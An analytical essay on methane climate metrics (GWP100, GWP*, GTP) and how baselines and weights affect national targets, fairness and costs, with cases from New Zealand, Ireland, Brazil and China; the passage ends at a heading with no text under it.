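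In October 2026 the government was preparing to publish its annual Climate Action Plan 11 months late. The Irish Times' *Climate Action Plan to be published in November after 11-month delay* (2026) reported that ministers would use it to rebut opposition claims that they had lowered their climate ambitions. By mid-November they had postponed it again, to December, according to The Irish Times' *Two plans to rescue Ireland’s climate ambitions set for publication* (2026).

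## Should past emissions set the baseline?

New Zealand's methane target and Ireland's proposed budgets both start from the country's existing methane emissions and require only that the country stop adding to warming. A country with a large, steady herd can meet that requirement with a small cut. Critics say it should cut much more, because its methane keeps the planet hotter for as long as the herd remains.

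The table compares three invented countries using a GWP100 of 28 and the 2021 version of GWP*. Over 20 years, country A's methane emissions stay at 1 million tonnes a year, B's fall from 1 million to 900,000, and C's rise from 100,000 to 200,000. The last column uses Collins and Frame's figure that emitting one more tonne of methane every year warms the planet about as much as releasing 3,000 tonnes of CO2 once. Amounts in the table are in millions of tonnes.

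| | Methane 20 years ago | Methane now | GWP100 total this year | GWP* total this year | Lasting warming at today's emissions, as a single release of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 28.0 | 7.8 | 3,000 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 25.2 | −4.8 | 2,700 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 600 |
| All three | 2.1 | 2.1 | 58.8 | 16.5 | 6,300 |

C emits the least methane but has the highest GWP* total, because a tonne that continues an old source counts as about 8 tonnes of CO2, while a tonne added in the past 20 years counts as about 127. The 100,000 tonnes C added in that period account for 12.7 million of its total of 13.5 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

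The GWP* figures correctly describe the changes in temperature. C's methane is adding to warming quickly, A's did most of its warming decades ago, and B's contribution is shrinking. C's high total is also temporary. If its emissions stay at 200,000 tonnes a year, after two decades GWP* will count them as only 1.6 million tonnes of CO2 a year. But A's methane sustains about five times as much warming as C's will, and the GWP* column doesn't show this.

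Together, the three countries emit the same amount of methane as they did 20 years ago, and their GWP* totals add up to that of one country emitting a steady 2.1 million tonnes of methane. The dispute is about how to divide that sum. If B had not cut its emissions and C had not increased its own, the temperature would be about the same, but B's total would be 12.7 million tonnes higher and C's 12.7 million lower. In a carbon market at $50 a tonne, C would owe about $675 million this year and B would receive about $240 million, although B emits four and a half times as much methane as C.

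### The charge of grandfathering

Grandfathering means giving a larger future allowance to those who emitted more in the past. In *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, Rogelj and Schleussner (2019) argued that GWP* does this whenever a single country uses it. For example, if each of the invented countries had to cut its methane emissions to zero as measured by GWP*, A could go on emitting about 938,000 tonnes a year and C only 94,000.

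Rogelj and Schleussner calculated methane emissions per person in 2015 for ten countries and the European Union. They used the 2018 version of GWP*, which counts steady emissions as zero. The last column below converts their results to the 2021 version, which counts steady emissions at 28 percent of their GWP100 value. Figures are in tonnes of CO2-equivalent per person.

| | GWP100 | GWP*, 2018 version | GWP*, 2021 version (approximate) |
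|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Russia | 6.5 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| Ireland | 3.2 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| United States | 2.3 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Fiji | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| European Union | 1.0 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Senegal | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| India | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Australians emit nearly five times as much methane per person as Europeans, yet the 2018 version assigns both minus 2.2 tonnes. China and Brazil move up the ranking because their emissions have grown. A country's result depends on whether its emissions have been rising, which is more common in developing countries. But the results do not divide neatly between rich and poor, since Russia ranks first and India's figure falls almost to zero.

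The 2021 version weakens the charge for New Zealand, whose total more than triples because it emits so much methane at a steady rate. It does little to weaken it for Ireland, Australia, the United States or the European Union, whose totals all stay below zero.

Rogelj and Schleussner also argue that holding methane's warming steady is not enough, because methane's warming, unlike CO2's, fades when emissions fall, and ways to cut methane already exist. They conclude that countries should bring methane emissions down to the lowest level they can achieve together, and then divide what remains equally or at least fairly. A poor country with few cattle could then expand its herds to feed its people without a penalty.

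To show how much the baseline matters, they replaced each country's past emissions with an equal share per person of some global level of methane:

$$E_{\text{we}}(t)=28\times100\times\frac{E(t)-S(t)}{20}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the country's share. They tried four global baselines: 2015 emissions, a level that falls by 10 percent over 20 years (enough to hold methane's warming steady in their climate model), half the 2015 level, and zero. With a share based on 2015 emissions, China's total is close to zero. With a baseline of zero, New Zealand's total exceeds 40 tonnes per person, about five times its CO2 emissions.

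These alternative totals are less convincing as measures of warming. With a baseline of zero, the formula adds 140 tonnes of CO2 every year for each tonne of methane emitted that year. After 20 years, the total for a steady source of one tonne a year reaches 2,800 tonnes, which roughly matches its lasting warming, but the formula keeps adding 140 tonnes a year. Rogelj and Schleussner also acknowledge that dividing by one year instead of 20 would have made the zero-baseline totals 20 times as large, and they call this arbitrariness a "profound disadvantage". Their calculations show that the choice of baseline can change a country's total enormously, but they don't establish what that total should be.

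### The reply: a metric describes, governments decide

Several of the researchers who developed GWP* replied in *Comment on ‘Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’* (Cain, Shine and colleagues, 2021). They mainly argue that a metric can inform policy without dictating it. GWP* estimates how emissions change the temperature. It does not require every country to aim for zero, and governments decide what is fair when they set targets.

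They describe three sources that now emit the same amount of methane: one long-established, one new and one that has just halved its emissions. GWP100 treats all three alike. They think this can also be unfair, because it understates the effect of the new source and gives no extra credit to the one that cut its emissions.

Cain and colleagues also distinguish between grandfathering emissions and grandfathering warming. A government that wanted to hold countries responsible for the past could add up their GWP* totals from the first herd onwards instead of looking at one recent year. Country A's total would then be about 3 billion tonnes of CO2, several times C's. Critics as well as farmers can therefore use the metric to support their case, depending on when the count begins.

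Cain and colleagues' hardest question for the critics is why a country with steady methane emissions should have to undo the warming its methane has caused, if few people say that a country that has stopped emitting CO2 must also remove its past CO2. The question resembles Allen's comparison of a livestock industry with such a country. Cain and colleagues argue that it is a value judgement to call methane's warming "avoidable" but not the warming that a country could reverse by removing CO2.

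The parallel is useful but incomplete, because country A must keep emitting methane to maintain its warming, while the CO2 emitter has stopped emitting. If cutting methane is cheaper than removing CO2 for the same effect on temperature, there is also a practical reason to ask more of A, but that cost difference doesn't show that past methane is worse than past CO2.

Rogelj and Schleussner disputed some of these points the same month in *Reply to Comment on* (2021). But the two sides partly agree. Rogelj and Schleussner accept that GWP* links global emissions to temperature well, and Cain and colleagues accept that fairness requires more than a metric.

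### Keeping the metric and the target apart

New Zealand's experience supports the claim that the grandfathering comes from the target. The review panel relied on a climate model, and the law sets a percentage cut in methane itself, so neither step required GWP*. *The New Faces of GWP*, a briefing by the campaign group Changing Markets Foundation, claims that policymakers use terms such as "no additional warming" to obscure their use of GWP*. In New Zealand, though, the baseline would favour existing herds just as much without GWP*.

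Ordinary percentage targets favour past emitters too. If A and C both had to cut methane by 30 percent from their levels of 20 years ago, A could still emit 700,000 tonnes and C only 70,000. Using GWP100 does not change this. Governments can reduce this advantage by setting different percentages for different countries, but they can do that under GWP* as well.

Even so, GWP* makes the two harder to separate because it builds a baseline into each year's figure. A target of "30 percent below 2020" has an explicit, fixed base year, but a GWP* total compares current emissions with those 20 years earlier, so its baseline moves forward every year. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell whether a country emits little methane or has emitted a lot for a long time.

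The main danger is that a government changes the metric but keeps the old target. Rogelj and Schleussner calculate that if New Zealand halved its methane emissions between 2015 and 2035, the 2018 version of GWP* would give it a credit in 2035 of about two and a half times its annual CO2 emissions. The methane cut would lower the temperature. But if the country used the credit towards a net zero target designed for GWP100, it could claim to have met the target while burning as much fossil fuel as before.

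Researchers disagree about whether that would break the Paris Agreement. Rogelj and Schleussner infer that the Agreement's net zero goal is based on GWP100, because the scientific reports behind it used that metric. Cain and colleagues answer that only the Agreement's members can interpret it, and that in 2018 the members adopted GWP100 for reporting emissions, not for setting targets. The Agreement's text names no metric, which supports Cain and colleagues. But governments that accepted the goal after reading scenarios in GWP100 had some reason to expect that its meaning would not change.

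The argument over Ireland tests the distinction further, because it concerns temperature neutrality and both sides used climate models. In a published comment, Wheatley defended neutrality partly by arguing that Ireland would cut its methane by 41 percent, compared with 24 percent for the EU in a net zero scenario. Duffy, Doedens and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Comment on ‘National temperature neutrality, agricultural methane and climate policy’*, respond that Ireland starts from a much higher level. Its agricultural methane has grown by about 13 percent since 1990, while the EU's has fallen by more than 20 percent. Even after a 41 percent cut, Ireland would still emit 67.5 kilograms of methane per person from farming and land use in 2050, more than five times the per-person figure for the rest of the EU.

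Both sets of figures can be correct, because Wheatley measures how far Ireland moves from its own past emissions, while Duffy's team measures how large each person's share would be afterwards. Duffy and colleagues accept that models can estimate a country's effect on temperature, but say that this doesn't show whether the emissions are justified. Cain and colleagues themselves draw a similar distinction between describing warming and deciding what is fair.

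Duffy and colleagues' more original objection is that neutrality works only if few countries adopt it. Ireland's calculation assumes that other countries cut methane steeply. If Ireland cuts less than the EU's plan expects, other members must cut more, which gives them a reason to adopt neutrality too. Duffy and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom". The New Zealand panel's results suggest that the standard would also loosen as more countries adopted it, because a country needs a smaller cut to hold its warming steady when the rest of the world keeps emitting.

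Nobody has yet observed such a race, and Duffy and colleagues illustrate it with a diagram instead of measuring how governments respond to each other. EU law would also slow it, because Ireland must cut emissions from sectors outside the EU carbon market, such as farming, transport and buildings, to 42 percent below 2005 levels by 2030, however those emissions affect temperature. The worry is still sound, because if every country assumes that the others will make the deep cuts, no country will make them.

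### The scientists' letters of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, 26 climate scientists wrote to New Zealand's prime minister, Christopher Luxon, as his government considered a weaker methane target. Mathias (2025) reports in *Changing our methane standards could set a ‘dangerous precedent’, scientists warn* that they said "no additional warming" ignored scientific evidence and redefined climate action as holding each source's warming at its current level. Kivi (2025) reports in *Controversy around NZ’s methane target hits international press* that the Financial Times put the story on its front page.

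Paul Behrens, an Oxford professor who signed the letter, compared the policy to pouring 100 barrels of pollution into a river, reducing this to 90 and expecting credit. Country B has made exactly that cut, and GWP* gives it credit. The comparison is a fair objection to calling B harmless, but a less fair one to recording that B's cut helped, since the river is cleaner than it was.

Luxon dismissed the signatories as "worthies" and told them to send their letters to other countries. According to Mathias, Luxon argued that if New Zealand produced less milk and beef, countries with less efficient farms would produce them instead. That could be a good reason not to shrink herds, depending on how much production would move and where. It is a weaker reason to reject a tighter methane target, because farmers can also meet the target by cutting the methane from each animal.

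A second statement, issued on 21 May 2026 by 42 climate scientists and other academics, warned against misusing GWP*, temperature neutrality and "no additional warming" in setting targets (University College Cork, *Scientist statement on misuse of new approaches to methane*, 2026). It was more careful than the earlier letter. In passages quoted in Agriland's *Scientists express 'concern' about 'misuse of new approaches to methane'*, the signatories accept that the approaches are "rooted in legitimate scientific methodologies". They object that governments and industry groups increasingly use them to justify targets below what high-emitting countries could readily achieve. They say this rewards countries and companies with high past emissions and penalises those with low emissions "who need space to develop".

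Inside Climate News' *Top Climate Scientists Accuse the Livestock Industry of Pushing Fuzzy Math* reports the signatories' estimate that temperature neutrality would let Ireland emit 9 million more tonnes of CO2-equivalent from 2031 to 2035, equal to about 3 percent of Ireland's first five-year budget. The signatories worry more that other countries will copy the approach, and Behrens said that other countries were now seriously considering such targets.

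Drew Shindell, a climate scientist at Duke University who also signed, instead proposes judging a country's responsibility by comparing its current emissions with those of centuries ago. Country A would then be responsible for nearly all of its methane. This is a reasonable way to measure what A has contributed to warming, and GWP* can do it if the calculation starts early enough. But an early start date doesn't by itself determine how much of that warming A must undo.

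The two letters show that many climate scientists oppose these targets. The signatories' warnings about methane's effect on near-term warming carry scientific authority, but their claims about privilege and space to develop are ethical, and climate scientists have no more authority on those than anyone else. The first letter mixed the two kinds of claim when it said that a target of no additional warming ignores scientific evidence. New Zealand's panel had used standard methods, and the signatories objected to the aim the government had given it.

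Ireland's climate department told Agriland that Irish rules require it to account for methane by EU and international standards, and that the minister was still considering the response to the proposed budgets. Kate Acland, chair of the farm groups' coalition, had earlier argued for change, saying that GWP100 misstates methane's warming, especially when emissions are falling. The 42 scientists could accept her argument about GWP100 and still oppose the targets.

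### The Greenpeace analysis

Greenpeace International commissioned an analysis from the consultancy Cerulogy and published it on 29 October 2026. Greenpeace campaigns for smaller herds and binding limits on farm emissions, so it has a stake in the result. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *‘Bookkeeping Trick’ and Fuzzy Math Conceal the Climate Impacts of Beef* (2026), Cerulogy examined the ten largest livestock exporters, including Brazil and the United States, among the countries in the Global Methane Pledge, an agreement to cut methane by 30 percent by 2030. Industry groups did not respond to the reporter's request for comment.

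Cerulogy found that these countries could report a 30 percent reduction under GWP* after cutting their methane by only 0.6 percent between 2020 and 2030. The result assumes that all ten switch to GWP* and measure progress as a percentage of their 2020 total. No country had done this in its official reports or targets by October 2025, so the analysis describes a possible misuse.

Other figures that Greenpeace gives make it possible to work out where the 30 percent comes from. If the ten countries really cut methane by 30 percent, they would report 640 million tonnes for 2030 under GWP100 and minus 898 million under GWP*. Greenpeace describes the 640 million tonnes as methane, but they must be CO2-equivalent, because it adds them to the 898 million to get a gap of 1,538 million. If Cerulogy used the 2021 formula, these numbers imply the following history, in millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent:

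| Year | Methane under GWP100 | Methane 20 years earlier | GWP* total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 914 | 867 | 456 |
| 2030, no cut | 914 | 893 | 344 |
| 2030, cut of 0.6% | 909 | 893 | 320 |
| 2030, cut of 30% | 640 | 893 | −898 |

Most of the reported reduction comes from the moving baseline. GWP* compares 2020 with 2000, and 2030 with 2010, when emissions were higher. Even if the countries cut nothing, their GWP* total would fall by about 25 percent. Their actual cut of 0.6 percent adds only about 5 percentage points to that fall. Earlier versions of the formula give a similar split.

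The 30 percent figure describes a real change, since the countries' methane would be adding to warming about 30 percent more slowly in 2030 than in 2020. But Greenpeace's warning is justified on this point, because a newspaper reader who heard that Brazil and others had "cut emissions by 30 percent" would take it to mean something quite different.

Some of Greenpeace's other claims go too far. It says that the countries could log 898 million tonnes of negative emissions "without making any real change", but that figure assumes a 30 percent cut, which is a large change and would lower the temperature. It also describes the difference between the two metrics, 10 billion tonnes over the decade, as emissions wiped off the books. That difference comes from subtracting a measure of how fast warming is changing from a measure of the effect of each year's emissions, so it is not a quantity of gas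 that anyone has hidden.

Defenders of GWP* can answer the main charge with Cain and colleagues' distinction. The Global Methane Pledge concerns methane itself, so a country that cut its methane by 0.6 percent would have missed a 30 percent goal, whatever its GWP* total. If governments wanted to write the same goal in GWP* terms, they would have to change the number, because a 30 percent target under GWP* would be much weaker. By the reconstruction above, a 30 percent cut in methane takes the ten countries' GWP* total from 456 million tonnes to minus 898 million, a fall of almost 300 percent.

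That answer clears the formula of blame, but governments could still misuse it. They would need to rewrite their targets whenever they changed the metric, and those with the most to gain from a switch would have the least reason to rewrite them. If every country had to publish its methane emissions in tonnes, it would be easy to spot a government that changed the metric but not its target. Readers could also work out methane emissions per person, which Cain and colleagues argue are a clearer guide to who emits most than any CO2-equivalent total.

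### What evidence can settle

Better evidence would settle some parts of the disagreement. Studies could establish how cheaply farmers can cut methane without shrinking their herds, and how much production would move abroad if one country required these cuts. The next rounds of national budgets will show whether governments use falling methane to excuse higher CO2 emissions and whether other countries copy New Zealand.

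In Rogelj and Schleussner's model, warming from methane stays level if global methane emissions fall by about 10 percent over 20 years. For paths that limit warming to 1.5°C, they assume that countries using every available method would cut these emissions by around half from the 2015 level. So if every country only held its own methane's warming steady, the world would fall far short of such a path, and some countries would need to do more for the world to follow one.

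Measuring methane can't settle which countries should do more, because that is a question of fairness. Country A can point out that C is responsible for the recent growth in emissions. C can reply that A emits five times as much and became rich while doing so. Giving each person an equal share of emissions would favour C if it has more people, but A might answer that much of its beef and milk feeds people elsewhere. That argument is weaker for Ireland, since Duffy and colleagues found that only 0.3 percent of its animal-product exports reach poor countries with too little food.

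Governments also have to decide whether those who caused past warming have a duty to reverse it. If they do, A should cut its methane well below the level that keeps its warming steady, and countries that grew rich on coal and oil should remove some of their old CO2. Applying that principle only to farmers would be hard to justify, and so would excusing A while asking C to stop growing.

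## Which countries gain and lose when the metric changes

The choice among metrics that ignore past emissions also changes how countries' emissions compare. Under GWP100, New Zealand and Ireland each report net emissions of about 55 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. New Zealand's total would be about 50 percent larger than Ireland's under GWP20, but little more than half of Ireland's under GTP100.

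The table shows four countries' totals in millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent, with each country's share of the four-country total in brackets.

| Country and year | Methane's share under GWP100 | GWP20 | GWP100 | GTP100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2024 | 67% | 128 (0.66%) | 55 (0.37%) | 23 (0.18%) |
| Ireland, 2025 | 26% | 84 (0.43%) | 55 (0.37%) | 43 (0.33%) |
| Brazil, 2020 | 31% | 2,870 (14.7%) | 1,780 (11.9%) | 1,300 (10.1%) |
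| China, 2021 | 13% | 16,400 (84.2%) | 13,000 (87.3%) | 11,500 (89.4%) |
| All four | 15% | 19,500 | 14,900 | 12,900 |

The calculation uses the IPCC's 2013 weights for methane, which are 84, 28 and 4, and leaves the other gases' weights unchanged. New Zealand's inventory, from the Ministry for the Environment (2026), gives 54.83 million tonnes in total, of which 36.56 million are methane. Dividing the methane by 28 gives 1.306 million tonnes of the gas itself, and the other gases make up the remaining 18.27 million. The three totals are then

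$$18.27+84\times1.306\approx128,\qquad 18.27+28\times1.306\approx55,\qquad 18.27+4\times1.306\approx23$$

Ireland's total comes from the Environmental Protection Agency's *Ireland’s Provisional Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2026), and methane's share of its farm emissions comes from Agriland's *Agriculture GHG emissions down 0.2% in 2025*. The Irish row leaves out a small amount of methane from waste. China's figures come from its first transparency report to the UN, as reported in Dialogue Earth's *China’s carbon peak yet to come*. Brazil's row is rougher because it combines O Popular's methane figures with totals implied by Oliveira Fiorini and colleagues' shares for farming.

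The totals include land use, although for Brazil this is inferred from the size of the total. New Zealand's forests and other land absorb 28 percent of its gross emissions. Including this absorption raises methane's share of the country's emissions from 48 to 67 percent, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *New Zealand's Greenhouse Gas Inventory* (2026).

If methane makes up a fraction $s$ of any country's total under GWP100, switching to GWP20 multiplies the total by $1+2s$, and switching to GTP100 multiplies it by $1-\tfrac{6}{7}s$. Every country's total rises under GWP20, but a country's share of the group's total rises only if its methane fraction is higher than the group's. China's is lower, so its share falls slightly. Methane is about 7 percent of Germany's emissions, so Germany's total would rise by about 14 percent, compared with a 31 percent rise for the four countries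 together.

If the four countries paid for a $10 billion climate fund in proportion to their total emissions, switching from GWP100 to GWP20 would save China about $320 million and cost Brazil about $280 million. New Zealand would pay only about $29 million more, but that would raise its contribution by nearly 80 percent.

### What happens to a percentage target

Most climate pledges are percentage cuts from a country's own past emissions. A higher weight makes methane count for more in both the starting and final totals, so the effect on the pledge depends on how much of its methane the country cuts.

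Suppose that New Zealand and China each have to bring total emissions 40 percent below today's level, and that each cuts its nitrous oxide and fluorinated gases by 40 percent. If $C$ is today's CO2, $M$ is today's methane in tonnes of the gas, $w$ is methane's weight and $m$ is the fraction of methane that the country cuts, then

$$\text{CO}_2\text{ still allowed}=0.6\,C+w\,M\,(m-0.4)$$

New Zealand emits 31.4 million tonnes of CO2, not counting what its forests absorb, and 1.304 million tonnes of methane. If it cut methane by 20 percent and methane had a weight of 28, it would be allowed to emit $0.6\times31.4-28\times1.304\times0.2\approx11.5$ million tonnes of CO2, or 37 percent of its current CO2 emissions. The table gives this percentage for each metric and for a deeper methane cut. China's CO2 figure is net of what its land absorbs.

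| CO2 still allowed, as a share of today's | GWP20 | GWP100 | GTP100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, methane cut by 20% | −10% | 37% | 57% |
| China, methane cut by 20% | 50% | 57% | 60% |
| New Zealand, methane cut by 60% | 130% | 83% | 63% |
| China, methane cut by 60% | 70% | 63% | 60% |

With the small methane cut, New Zealand would have to remove more CO2 than it emits if GWP20 were used, but could keep more than half its CO2 emissions if GTP100 were used. With the large cut, the order reverses, and under GWP20 New Zealand could burn more fossil fuel than it does now. If it cut methane by exactly 40 percent, the last term in the formula would be zero, so the choice of metric would make no difference.

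A government gains from a low methane weight if it expects its methane to fall more slowly than its target requires, and from a high weight if it expects its methane to fall faster. A country with high methane emissions therefore doesn't necessarily gain from a low weight. This may matter for China, where methane from underground coal mines made up 4.7 percent of 2021 emissions excluding land use, according to China's *First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change*. That is more than methane from livestock digestion (2.3 percent) and rice fields (1.7 percent) combined. If China closes mines as it burns less coal, much of that methane will disappear along with the CO2. New Zealand can't expect a similar drop in methane from its cattle and sheep.

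Ireland's binding target shows how the choice of metric moves the burden between sectors. Irish law requires a 51 percent cut in emissions between 2018 and 2030, and the Irish EPA puts 2025 emissions only 14.5 percent below the 2018 level. This implies a 2018 total of 64.5 million tonnes and a limit of 31.6 million in 2030. If farm methane was the same in 2018 as in 2025 and stays at that level until 2030, all other sources together would have to cut their emissions by 58 percent in five years under GWP100. If the 51 percent target were kept but recalculated with GTP100, the required cut would fall to 42 percent. With GWP20, it would rise to 93 percent. Irish drivers and homeowners therefore have almost as much at stake in methane's weight as farmers do.

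### What the models say about cost

A country's total in CO2-equivalent is an accounting figure, and a larger total does not necessarily mean higher costs. Economists estimate the costs with models like the one Manne and Richels used, except that everyone trades gases at the official weights. When those weights don't match how much each gas matters for meeting the climate goal, companies make some expensive cuts and leave cheaper ones undone.

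Aaheim, Fuglestvedt and Godal made an early estimate of this waste in *Costs Savings of a Flexible Multi-Gas Climate Policy*. They calculated that using GWPs raises the world's costs by about 2 percent compared with ideal weights, while ignoring every gas except CO2 raises them by about 11 percent. Including methane at all therefore saves far more than getting its weight exactly right. But even 2 percent came to between $16 billion and $106 billion a year, depending on the goal.

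*How climate metrics affect global mitigation strategies and costs* (Harmsen, van den Berg and colleagues, 2016) compares metrics across four models, because earlier studies had used one model each and disagreed. Only the metric changed between runs. Every run had to bring global forcing to the same level by 2100, with one carbon price everywhere and every technology available. The next table shows how much the total discounted cost differed from the cost under GWP100 with methane's original weight of 21, for a goal that roughly corresponds to 2°C of warming.

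| Model | GWP20 | GTP100 | GTP with a fixed target year (2100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGE | −2.2% | +89.6% | +5.3% |
| MERGE-ETL | +2.0% | +7.3% | −0.1% |
| MESSAGE | +0.9% | +13.7% | −4.7% |
| REMIND | +1.4% | +20.6% | +1.2% |
| Average | +0.5% | +32.8% | +0.4% |

More than tripling methane's weight, from 21 to 72, changed the average cost by half a percent, because most of the available methane cuts are already cost-effective at the lower weight. Under GTP100, many of those cuts are no longer cost-effective, and the world has to make up for them with more expensive cuts in CO2.

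The large figures for GTP100 may be too high. Harmsen and colleagues used an older formula that gave methane a weight of only 0.4, a tenth of the IPCC's 2013 value, and they expected lower costs with the IPCC's number. The average also depends heavily on one model, IMAGE, in which the goal could be met only by starting CO2 cuts very early; the other three models averaged 14 percent. For the weaker goal of about 2.5°C, the four-model average was 22 percent.

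Differences between IMAGE and the other models also explain some of the disagreement about the target-year GTP, which is supposed to be close to the cheapest metric. The other models optimize over the whole century, while IMAGE calculates each year's decisions without foresight and limits how fast methane cuts can grow. Under a methane weight that starts below 1 and reaches 102 in 2100, farms and gas companies in IMAGE do little for decades and then can't catch up. Real companies probably have more foresight than those in IMAGE and less than those in the other models, so the projected saving of up to 5 percent may well never appear.

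*Implications of alternative metrics to account for non-CO2 GHG emissions* (Reisinger and Stroombergen, 2011), a report for New Zealand's agriculture ministry, examined who bears these costs. Its global results, from one version of MESSAGE, were close to the later ones. GTP100 raised costs by 5 to 20 percent, and a GTP aimed at 2100 lowered them by 4 to 5 percent. Nearly all the difference came from the energy sector. When farms and other sources cut less methane, power companies had to replace fossil fuel plants sooner, which cost more than the methane emitters saved.

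Leaving farms out of climate policy had the same effect on a larger scale, raising the world's costs by 15 to 50 percent. A very low weight for methane partly exempts them in the same way. In the model, a rising weight also moved costs between generations. The GTP aimed at 2100 cost less than GWP100 over the whole century but reduced economic output more in 2100 itself. If a later generation abandoned the metric for that reason, the saving would be lost or the world would miss its goal.

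### New Zealand and Norway

Reisinger and Stroombergen then fed the global carbon and food prices into a model of New Zealand's economy. They assumed the country would have to cut its net emissions to 15 percent below the 1990 gross level by 2020 and 50 percent below it by 2050. Judged only by its emissions accounts, New Zealand should clearly gain from GTP100, because its farm methane would count for far less.

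In the model, New Zealand often gained nothing from using GTP100 instead of the GWP. If every country charged farmers for their emissions, food prices rose around the world, and New Zealand earned more from its exports than it paid for its methane. Under GTP100 it paid less for methane, but its competitors did too, so food prices rose less and the lower export earnings cancelled out the savings. If scientists found a good way to reduce the methane from animals' digestion, New Zealand gained more under the GWP, because each tonne of avoided methane was worth more.

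New Zealand did worst when other governments took responsibility for their farm emissions but shielded their farmers from the emissions price. Food prices then rose less, and New Zealand still had to account for its methane. In that case, GTP100 made its position slightly worse in 2020 but cut its loss of national income in 2050 from 5.6 to 4.5 percent. Reisinger and Stroombergen concluded that New Zealand's result depends much more on whether other countries charge their farmers than on the choice of metric.

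The model assumes that all countries take part and that people foresee future prices. New Zealand has since kept animal methane out of its emissions trading scheme, and there is still no worldwide price on farm emissions. So the conditions under which GTP100 brought New Zealand no benefit don't currently exist. But the result is a good reason not to read national gains and losses straight from an emissions table, because what the metric does to a food exporter's competitors also affects the exporter.

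In Norway the metric had a larger direct effect. Godal and Fuglestvedt (2002), in *Testing 100-year global warming potentials*, used Norwegian data to compare ways of meeting the country's Kyoto target. The metric significantly affected the cost but only moderately affected the mix of gases Norway would cut. They still concluded that the choice of metric mattered little for the general design of Norwegian climate policy, because negotiators of later treaties could adjust the cost in other ways. For example, Norway could ask for a weaker target if a new metric made its target more expensive.

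### Does the metric matter more to countries than to the world?

Researchers often conclude that the choice of metric hardly changes the world's total cost but has a much larger effect on how the burden is split between countries and industries. In Harmsen and colleagues' comparison, average costs under GWP100, GWP20 and the target-year GTP were within about 1 percent of each other, but GTP100 was more expensive in all four models. The conclusion about total cost also assumes a single worldwide carbon price, so that a company facing high costs can always buy cuts from somebody else. Without such trade, a poor choice of weight would probably waste more money.

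The second half is plausible, but fewer studies have tested it. The accounting effects are large, since New Zealand's share of the four-country total is more than three times as high under GWP20 as under GTP100, but the studies of New Zealand and Norway suggest that changes in prices and targets can cancel much of this. According to UNFCCC's record of the 2023 workshop on metrics, the IPCC's representative said that GWP100 is cheaper than GTP100 for the world as a whole but may cost some countries or industries more. The representative added that research on how newer metrics, such as GWP*, divide the burden was only beginning.

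The evidence is strongest for the shift between industries, but its direction depends on what stays fixed. In the global models, the climate goal stays the same, so a lower methane weight moves costs from farmers to energy companies and their customers. In the Irish calculation, the percentage target stays the same and farm methane does not fall, so a lower weight lets drivers and homeowners cut less, and the planet warms more. The effect on whole countries is less certain because it also depends on trade. For example, countries that export coal, oil or gas have some interest in a high methane weight, because every extra cut in methane leaves room for more CO2.

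A new metric would shift obligations between countries most just after a switch, before governments had revised their old targets. A change in a technical annex could then alter how much a country must cut its emissions without anyone proposing a weaker target.

### Do governments back the metric that favours them?

Of the four countries, Brazil has the position that most clearly matches its interest. Its government has long argued for the GTP, and under GTP100 its total emissions fall by 27 percent and its share of the four countries' emissions from 11.9 to 10.1 percent. Climate Analytics warns in general terms against new metrics that look scientifically favourable in one country's circumstances.

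But Brazil's 2035 pledge to emit no more than 1,050 million tonnes uses GWP100, even though this is where Brazil would gain most from using the GTP. Under GWP100, Brazil's 2020 methane emissions would take up about 550 million tonnes of that limit. Under GTP100 they would take up about 80 million, so the same limit would have been far easier to meet, though other governments would surely have noticed the change of metric.

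Under GTP100, New Zealand's net emissions total would fall by 57 percent, a larger gain than Brazil's in proportion to its size. Its government has instead sought relief for farmers through a separate, weaker methane target, which works under any metric. New Zealand uses GWP100 in its official inventory, but the Paris rules require this, so it is not evidence of a preference. A test based only on metrics would leave out the New Zealand policy that helps its livestock industry most.

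Ireland's official bodies disagree. Its climate advisers proposed temperature neutrality and a budget of 160 million tonnes for 2031 to 2035, up from the 151 million parliament had provisionally set. A parliamentary committee rejected the reasoning, and the Irish EPA reported in July 2026 that the government had not adopted the new figure. National interest does not seem to explain this, because a country with so many cattle would be expected to accept the larger budget quickly.

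New York is a stronger counterexample because for seven years it used accounting rules that made its own emissions look much larger. However, it is a state and has no seat in the UN talks.

It is hard to tell whether China would gain or lose from a switch to GWP20. The switch would lower China's share of the four-country total but raise its reported emissions by 26 percent. The effect on a percentage target would depend on how fast China cut its coal-mine methane.

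Records of the talks are of limited use for testing whether other countries' positions follow their interests. At the 2023 workshop, one participant pressed the IPCC experts twice to confirm that steady methane emissions from farming cause no further warming. That answer would help a country with large herds. But the UNFCCC does not name the speaker's country, and guessing it from the question would assume that countries argue for what benefits them, which is the claim being tested.

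Even a clear match between a country's interests and the metric it supports does not show that those interests were the motive. Some matches will occur by chance, because a country that emits a lot of methane and expects to cut it slowly will gain from any metric that gives methane less weight than GWP100 does, and several of the well-known alternatives do. A large cattle industry may also explain both the interest and the preference, since it gives a government more reason to study methane. That government is likely to learn about the real faults of GWP100 earlier than one whose emissions come mostly from coal.

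Cases where a government's stated principle conflicts with its interest would provide better evidence. Brazil's argument for the GTP could be one. Weighting gases by their effect on peak warming gives methane less than its official weight at first, which suits Brazil, but more than its official weight from about 30 years before the peak. A government that accepted the rising weights would show that it meant the principle, whereas one that accepted only GTP100 would give its critics a much better case. A proposal in the UN talks that specified the target year would test this.

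## Weights already used in AI rules and the choices inside them

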